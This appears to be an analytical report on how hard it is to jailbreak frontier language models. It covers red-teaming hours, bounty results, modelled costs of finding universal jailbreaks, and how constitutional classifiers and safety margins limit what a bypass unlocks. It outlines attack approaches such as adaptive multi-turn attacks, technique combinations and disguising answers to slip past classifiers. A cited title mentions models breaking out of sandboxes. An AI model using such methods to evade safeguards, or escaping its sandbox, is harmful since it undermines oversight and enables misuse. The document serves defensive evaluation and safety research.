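Fuzzers mostly search blindly, while a language model can read a refusal and adjust. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports tests of more than 500 attacker-target pairs of models. More capable models were better attackers, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This favours providers of the strongest models, because their attackers will often have access only to weaker ones.

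Providers can automate too. If automation multiplied testing and probing by the same factor, the limit on expected finds, 3H/T, wouldn't change. This holds only if an automated hour of testing is as likely to find any given jailbreak as an automated hour of probing, but a thousand copies of one testing model may all miss the same jailbreaks.

### Forecasting from failed attempts

The rule of three uses only the fact that no attack succeeded in a test. Failed attempts contain more information, because a language model's answers vary. A prompt that the model refuses once may still produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000.

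Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to predict failures that hadn't yet happened. For each prompt they measured p, the probability that it produces a given harmful answer. They then looked at how the highest values of p increase with the number of prompts. To make the trend a straight line, they converted each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

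When the threshold ψ is high, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. The team fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the top prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10⁸ tries, and the top prompt in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 4.5 and then about 3.4. The top prompt in 100,000 should then succeed about once in 2,400 tries, although no prompt in the original test came close to working.

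The experiments tested Claude models from 2024 with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings for this task, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test of 900 prompts with no failures would otherwise have given only an upper limit on the failure rate, with no estimate of the worst case.

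They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, which matches the Poisson table's figure for one expected find. Such a success isn't necessarily a reusable jailbreak, since the same prompt will probably fail next time.

The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues assumed that the prompts after release come from the same source as those in the test. Real attackers adapt, which would make the forecasts too low. The method also doesn't estimate how many hours of probing a given number of prompts represents.

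Other researchers have asked what happens when an attacker repeats the same request many times. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe two patterns for the chance that all k attempts fail:

- slow, or polynomial: C × k^(−ν)
- fast, or exponential: C × k^(−ν) × exp(−μk)

C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. The slow pattern appears when some requests have almost no chance of being jailbroken on any one attempt. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy requests but not on the hard ones. With ν at 0.5, for example, cutting the share of requests not yet jailbroken from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many attempts. The fast pattern appears when an attack is strong enough that every request has at least some minimum chance of being jailbroken on each attempt.

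In their experiments, a strong attack produced the fast pattern on a small Llama model but the slow one on a much more capable GPT model. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the fast pattern may be an artefact of small sets of test prompts, and that even the slow one isn't a clean power law. The formula exp(−rH) assumes a constant rate, so it describes the fast pattern. If the slow pattern also holds for strong hosted models, an estimate based on a single rate from early successes will understate how long the hardest requests take to jailbreak.

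### The missing inputs

Providers sometimes publish how many hours their testers spent, which gives an estimate of T. They do not publish H, the number of hours their users spend probing. They also do not publish what share of customers probe, how long those customers keep trying, how skilled they are, or how much of the work they automate.

If a service has 10 million customers and one in 1,000 probes for five hours, H is 50,000 hours. After 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, the upper limit is 150 finds. The limit is 15 if one customer in 10,000 probes, and 1,500 if one in 100 does. The share of jailbreaks in the WildChat records doesn't show how many customers probe or for how long, because it counts prompts. Bug bounties don't provide the hours either, since Maillart and colleagues found that the time researchers spend searching isn't public.

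Providers could estimate H, the hours customers spend searching for jailbreaks in a year, better than anyone else, because they can see which accounts keep rewording a blocked request. The estimate would still be rough, since a security professional whose legitimate work keeps hitting the safety margin looks much like someone probing it, and providers have few records for customers with no data retention. But unless H is published, at least to the nearest factor of ten, outsiders can only use a test that found no jailbreaks to put an upper limit on how many customers find per hour of searching. They can't work out how many to expect in a year.

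## What testing shows about how hard a universal jailbreak is to find

Outsiders don't know how long customers probe, but they have some evidence about the find rate. One red team found a universal jailbreak in six hours, while the participants in another exercise failed to find one in more than 4,000 hours. Much of the gap comes from who attacked, what they attacked and what counted as success. One research group has also expressed the cost of a search in dollars. These figures make models easier to compare but are easy to misread.

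### Red-teaming results in hours

In the largest test, which is also one of the oldest, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty on a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attempt got six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

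One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked, though the failure would have been just as useful to a misuser. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions, so customers shouldn't assume that a more usable system would have resisted jailbreaks equally well.

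In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the system online and let anyone try to get past it on eight questions. People sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the task, according to the company. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The next generation of classifiers did better. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the 1,700 hours of red-teaming mentioned earlier. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that testers made 198,000 attempts in that time and found narrower jailbreaks.

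Participants in the bounty of about 1,000 hours before Fable 5's launch attacked a different model, so their results are weaker evidence about Fable 5 than they seem. In its June system card, Anthropic describes two competitions it ran with Gray Swan, which organises red-teaming contests. In the public one, participants attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made roughly 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task.

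Only the private competition targeted Fable 5 itself, and it drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak. At the public competition's pace of about 100 attempts an hour, 2,000 submissions would take about 20 hours of work, although private submissions may well have taken longer. Unlike many paying customers, participants also couldn't use the API, which ruled out heavy automation, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

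The fastest published result is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of the model within six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings, where the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

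The last column below applies the 3/T limit to each exercise (4.7/T where testers found one jailbreak):

| Target | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest find rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier prototype | 4,720 | 0 | 1 per 1,600 hours |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Next-generation classifiers, January 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | 1 per 570 hours |
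| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, June 2026 | about 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 | 1 | too little data |

One find in six hours is about 600 times the rate of one in 3,700 hours. Some of this gap may reflect the safeguards, since the exercises covered different companies and subjects. But the attackers differed at least as much. The UK team breaks models professionally and used methods it had developed over years, and the six hours don't include that development time. Most people in an open contest start with much less experience, and many soon give up.

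A provider can't simply average these rates. It can use the thousands of hours to estimate how a large crowd of customers working mostly by hand will fare, and the six hours to estimate what a few well-prepared specialists can do.

### What the UK institute broke in Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic stated, accurately, that testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total and had not yet found a universal jailbreak. Two weeks later CNAS, citing Fable 5's system card, wrote, also accurately, that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to agentic work within days.

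The system card quotes the institute's findings. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row with its tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were working on changes that might achieve this. Testing was still under way when Fable 5 launched.

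Anthropic defines a universal cyber jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". It tests for this with complete tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system. The institute's jailbreak was not universal in that sense, because it did not reliably get the model to finish such tasks.

Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, used a threshold based on answers to questions. The jailbreak from the first few hours might have met such a threshold, but the institute did not say what share of questions it worked on. CNAS never calls this jailbreak universal, but it omits the word "sometimes" and the failure to complete long tasks, and it mentions Fable 5 immediately after GPT-5.5. A reader could therefore easily take the two results as equivalent.

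Anthropic uses a stricter definition because a model that carries out an attack from start to finish can help people with little skill, and can do so many times over. For the same reason, the company weighted its classifiers' training data towards long agentic tasks. But an intruder who can do the practical work may only need good answers to a few hard questions, so the jailbreak from the first few hours could already have been useful to them.

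The institute also warned against treating its times as a measure of Fable 5's robustness, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The times therefore don't show that Fable 5 was jailbroken faster than GPT-5.5. Anthropic had set a fairly modest target. It wanted the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Other testers' results are consistent with this. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, spent about five days applying an automated attack method that the UK institute had published. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. With a different approach, it got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It had developed that approach against an earlier version of the safeguards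 and needed five days just to adapt it to the launch version.

Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single questions. The UK team built a jailbreak that worked on questions of this kind in a few hours. Testing with public jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how well a model resists people who can write new ones.

### Newer models

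Anthropic published test results for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting the model to produce a complete working exploit on its own. By the 3/T limit, 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak is still compatible with a rate as high as one per 25 hours of expert work.

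The testers reported 11 possible narrow breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted use and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows individually. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean these breaks gave the testers little uplift, but this is not a measured result.

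Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both from the second group. This result isn't directly comparable to the UK institute's early result on Fable 5, which looks worse but came from a team of specialists. In Anthropic's own automated test, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were about equally robust. Fable 5.2 followed in November, so these results are for an older release.

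OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results as refusal rates, not hours. OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers and other production safeguards, so the results cover only one layer of protection. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

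OpenAI also used attackers that adapt over several turns, and scored the model by its worst result, so the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both kinds of test, but neither measures how long a person would need to get past the complete system.

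### FAR.AI's test of four models

The hours that different teams spend finding a jailbreak are hard to compare, so FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several companies' models and measured what they cost. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

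Trying every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so they tested in three rounds:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and went forward in a domain if it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests. Those that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as universal.

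This shortcut loses little. A combination that really works on 75% of requests passes the first round 97% of the time.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost per random find | Modelled cost to find one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
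| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The modelled ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the cost estimate rests on no universal jailbreak for either model.

The average cost per find is what the team spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By these figures, the team spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain it tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain.

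### What goes into the modelled cost

A real attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled somebody who takes the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and pays for a full test only if at least four succeed. The expected cost is:

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

- c is the average price of one attempt, based on the length of the texts and the provider's API prices.
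- The square bracket is the average number of attempts per combination. Everything gets 8, and the share s that passes this screening gets 95 more.
- N / W is the number of combinations the attacker expects to go through. N is the number in the pool. W adds up each one's chance of passing both the screening and the full test, so it is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks in the pool.
- D is a correction for near-duplicates.

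Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screening, W is 20 in a pool of 1,000, and D is 3. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination and expects to go through 50 combinations. The cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 3, or about $131.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest test size at which a combination with a true success rate of 75% wrongly passes no more than 5% of the time and one with a true rate of 85% passes at least 80% of the time. The team also adjusts each combination's measured success rate before calculating its chance of passing, which gives marginal combinations less weight. After this adjustment, a combination with a measured rate of 80% has about a 97% chance of passing the full test. The chance is a little over a third at 75% and about 1% at 70%.

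Without screening, the attacker's modelled costs are much higher, at $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For the near-duplicate correction, the overlap of two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every combination uses. If n equally good jailbreaks all overlap by a fraction ρ, the correction works out as:

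D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Ten jailbreaks with nothing in common give a D of 1. If they overlap by 30%, D is 3.7. If they are identical, D is 10, so the ten count as one.

The correction makes sense for a provider that might fix all ten jailbreaks with one patch, but less sense for estimating the attacker's cost. Someone who draws at random from 1,000 combinations, ten of which work, needs the same number of draws on average whether or not those ten resemble each other. The correction therefore probably makes the modelled costs too high for this kind of search.

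That helps explain why the modelled cost can be much higher than the average cost per find. For cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, FAR.AI gives an average of $24 and a modelled cost of $206. The modelled attacker also runs a longer final test than the team did. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the formula leaves out the attacker's own time, so neither figure is a market price.

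It also leaves out account bans. The $131 search above involves more than 2,600 harmful requests, and a provider that monitors its traffic has a good chance of noticing them and closing the account.

### How to read the $14,200 floor

When a search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, using the rule of three, which gives a minimum of $14,200. They interpret this as 95% confidence that an attacker will have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

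But the formula gives an average cost, so the minimum applies only to that average, and some attackers get lucky and spend less. If the average is μ dollars, the chance of success before spending x dollars is 1 − exp(−x/μ), which is the formula for the chance of at least one find with dollars in place of hours.

If μ is exactly $14,200, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much. Half of attackers succeed by the time they have spent about $9,800, and one in ten needs less than $1,500. If ten people each spend $1,420 on separate searches, the chance that at least one succeeds is also about 63%.

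The floor also can't be used to rank the models that reach it. It is $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, even though the companies charge different prices. The floor mostly reflects how many combinations the team tried. A model that would cost $20,000 to break and one that would cost $20 million would both appear as "over $14,200".

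The $14,200 figure is also the same with and without screening. This is odd because, when almost nothing passes the screening, an attacker who screens makes about 8 attempts per combination instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who doesn't screen, the formula gives only about $1,100 for one who does.

A bigger limitation is that the study covers only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, but acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Research at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence suggests that this matters for Claude. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826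 harmful requests. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found that the models resisted most attacks and that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks.

The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues tried their combinations on it in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak. The UK institute had found one in six hours that April. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak in the meantime, but a clean result on fixed attacks doesn't mean that a specialist would need a large budget. Six hours of work would cost $14,200 only if the specialist charged about $2,400 an hour.

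The automated judge missed 23.6% of successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed 33% of every combination's successes in biology, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten combinations did count as universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge may have missed universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where testing found none.

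The judge's miss rate is unknown for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the reviewers found no true jailbreaks in the 200 answers they read from those two models. All 246 true jailbreaks in the check came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Differences between providers

None of these problems changes the ranking much. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, under every setting of the cost model that Timm and colleagues tried. An undercount by the judge can't explain a gap between 385 universal jailbreaks and none. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model from Anthropic, also had none.

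In 2025, Davies reported that the UK institute took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and five hours to jailbreak others. Davies also compared two models released six months apart. The team jailbroke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but took more than seven hours to jailbreak the second.

More capable models are not necessarily more robust. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, a general measure of capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers. Timm and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI had each been improving layered defences for about a year or more, and that every weakness found in their own testing belonged to a type of attack that at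 least one provider already defends against.

Their data also suggest that a few thousand dollars of random testing can show a provider where an expert would do the most damage, and so where to invest. The expert's combinations worked best in almost exactly the same places as random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains.

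## How classifiers and their safety margin limit what a jailbreak unlocks

Separate classifiers make jailbreaks harder to find, and they can also limit what a successful jailbreak unlocks, because a provider can choose to block requests that are well short of dangerous. The drawback is that the classifiers can also block harmless work by legitimate customers.

### Training a classifier from written rules

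Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, permitted tasks include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while forbidden tasks include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. They considered the list of permitted tasks essential for keeping the classifier from refusing too much.

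A language model without refusal training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team produced more examples by translating and rewording these and combining them with known jailbreak techniques, and used another model to generate new attacks. They added harmless requests from contractors, then trained a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. To cover a new danger or correct a mistake, a developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

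After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability, p, that the finished answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as p exceeds a threshold. By then the user has seen the beginning, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early. For this reason, every partial answer in the training data has the same label as the complete answer.

In automated tests, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. But the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

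### Cheaper screening

That first system checked requests and answers separately, so attackers looked for ways to make the model give answers that seemed harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two attacks that disguised answers this way cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore end up with a much weaker model, though the gap between the two results suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

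The January 2026 version replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. This cut the rate of serious breaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing, the developers added a lighter classifier that screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The lighter classifier can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags are checked again, not refused.

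In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the activations that the main model computes anyway. For one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, the developers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't look like a harmful answer. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines both results:

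final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination beats either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (first system = 100) | Serious breaks per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
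| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious break here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions. The last three rows are based on two, five and one such breaks, so the differences between them may be due to chance. The reduction in computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% extra computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

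Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, which is correct relative to the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The drop is only about a third relative to the first row of the table, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

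### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 20 of them harmful, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. If it also blocks 18 of the 20 harmful requests, only about one blocked request in 280 is harmful. Harmful requests are so rare that even a classifier with a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than catches.

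The provider can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but then it misses more of the harmful requests. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 500 (0.05%) | 6 |
| Middle | 5,000 (0.5%) | 2 |
| Low | 50,000 (5%) | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops four more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 1,125 for each harmful one stopped. Lowering it from middle to low stops only one more harmful request and blocks another 45,000 harmless ones. That would be absurd for a request for a phishing email, but it might be reasonable for a request for help with a pathogen. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm one missed request can do, which differs by subject and rises as models become more capable.

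Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a check in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its answers. When the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Misuse that both systems miss doesn't lower these percentages. Because the check runs after the answer, a false alarm wastes some review effort but doesn't interrupt the customer, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than it could from a classifier that blocks.

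### How the margin contains a small bypass

Anthropic creates a safety margin by deliberately setting the classifiers' threshold low. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any previous launch, knowing this would block many more harmless requests.

The safety margin also helps against jailbreaks. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the harmful ones score above 70. The provider blocks everything above 40, so the safety margin runs from 40 to 70. Someone then finds a wording that lowers every score by 20 points. Requests that scored between 40 and 60 now get through, but they are probably all harmless. A harmful request that scored 75 now scores 55, and the classifier still blocks it. If the provider had set the threshold at 70, that request would have gotten through.

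A minor jailbreak lowers scores by less than the width of the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak lowers the scores for one kind of harmful request below the threshold but has little effect on other kinds, while a universal jailbreak lowers the scores for most kinds below it. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor.

The margin works less well if a disguise hides the subject completely. A request whose score drops from 95 to 5 gets past any margin customers would tolerate. For such requests, providers need the other layers and classifiers trained on similar disguises.

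### Four classes of cyber use

To decide what belongs inside the margin, a provider has to sort requests by how dangerous they are. Anthropic published four classes for Fable 5's cyber classifiers when it restored the model in July:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (simulated break-ins), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
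| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, education | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited class. Anthropic blocks them anyway because it thinks attackers gain far more from them.

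The rule for vulnerability finding is harder to apply because it depends on what other models can do. A request can move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one because a competitor releases a better model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a rule that is easier to check. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers without the source code are more likely to look.

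### Falling back to a weaker model

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker Claude model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the January system refused, because one session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.1% per request.

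The fallback makes a low threshold more tolerable, since a slightly worse answer is less annoying than none. API customers have to set it up themselves. An attacker whose request is flagged may still get help from the weaker model, which is also easier to jailbreak. In Anthropic's automated tests on mostly simple cyber tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. The fallback therefore limits misuse to roughly what Opus 4.8 can do. This is reassuring only as long as Opus 4.8 gives attackers little uplift.

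### Who pays for the margin

The fallback rate averages 5%, but it differs greatly between customers. *Claude Fable 5*, which the security company CovertSwarm wrote the day after launch, notes that a typical office worker would hardly notice the fallback, but for people in security, "that 5% is the job". *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

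The blogger thezvi defends the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Customers who object to getting Opus 5% of the time would otherwise get it all the time, thezvi argues, because Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable without strict safeguards. This is a good argument for launching with a wide margin, but it weakens as the provider learns which blocks are unnecessary.

Anthropic initially moved in the other direction. The new cyber classifier it added before restoring Fable 5 on 1 July flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recalls that users thought the unchanged model had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking company found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

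The same post reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, despite having identical weights, because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. False alarms can also come from material the customer didn't write. Opus 5's classifiers check files, search results and connected tools as well as the request, and according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, any of these can trigger a fallback.

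Biologists fared worse at first because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company was no longer sure that its earlier, narrower restrictions were enough. In biology, legitimate and dangerous work can be very hard to tell apart. For example, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened the restrictions on 7 August. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, so most of the earlier ones must have involved requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to allow. Fable 5 answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology,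 but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The August change shows that fewer false alarms don't have to mean weaker protection, because a better classifier can separate requests that an older one lumped together. Anthropic also reported fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers than from Fable 5's at launch, though Fable 5.1's are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Customers can see the drop in blocked requests themselves, but must rely mainly on Anthropic and its testers for the claim about strength.

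### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also screens in two steps. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast first classifier checks only whether the content is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines whatever the first one flags. Anthropic's January system, by contrast, looked for jailbreak attempts from the first step. Anthropic's screening for cybersecurity is now more like OpenAI's, because Fable 5.1's probe escalates anything that seems related to the subject. Making a harmful request sound like legitimate research is less likely to fool a topic filter, because the filter escalates legitimate research too.

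OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, which leaves OpenAI to judge how strict its classifiers must be. OpenAI measured the refusal rates it published for GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers switched off, so they don't help outsiders check that judgement or compare the classifiers' false alarms with Fable's.

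There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists classifiers and user monitoring among the measures its members use or are researching, but the list is little evidence of how strictly any one company applies them. The outside evidence described earlier, FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, predates Gemini 4.

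## How providers learn of jailbreaks after release

A classifier raises no alert when a jailbreak gets past it, so the provider has to find out by searching its records of customer activity or from someone outside the company. Searching works best for catching people who fail often before they succeed, and outside reports come only from people who find a jailbreak and think reporting it is worth the trouble.

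### Searching the logs

In log review, automated systems scan stored conversations and flag suspicious ones, and people then read some of those. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default no employee can read a business customer's stored conversations. If the system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log that reviewers cannot alter. OpenAI also uses automated and human review. SC Media reports that OpenAI considers severity, repeat behaviour and its legal obligations when deciding on enforcement.

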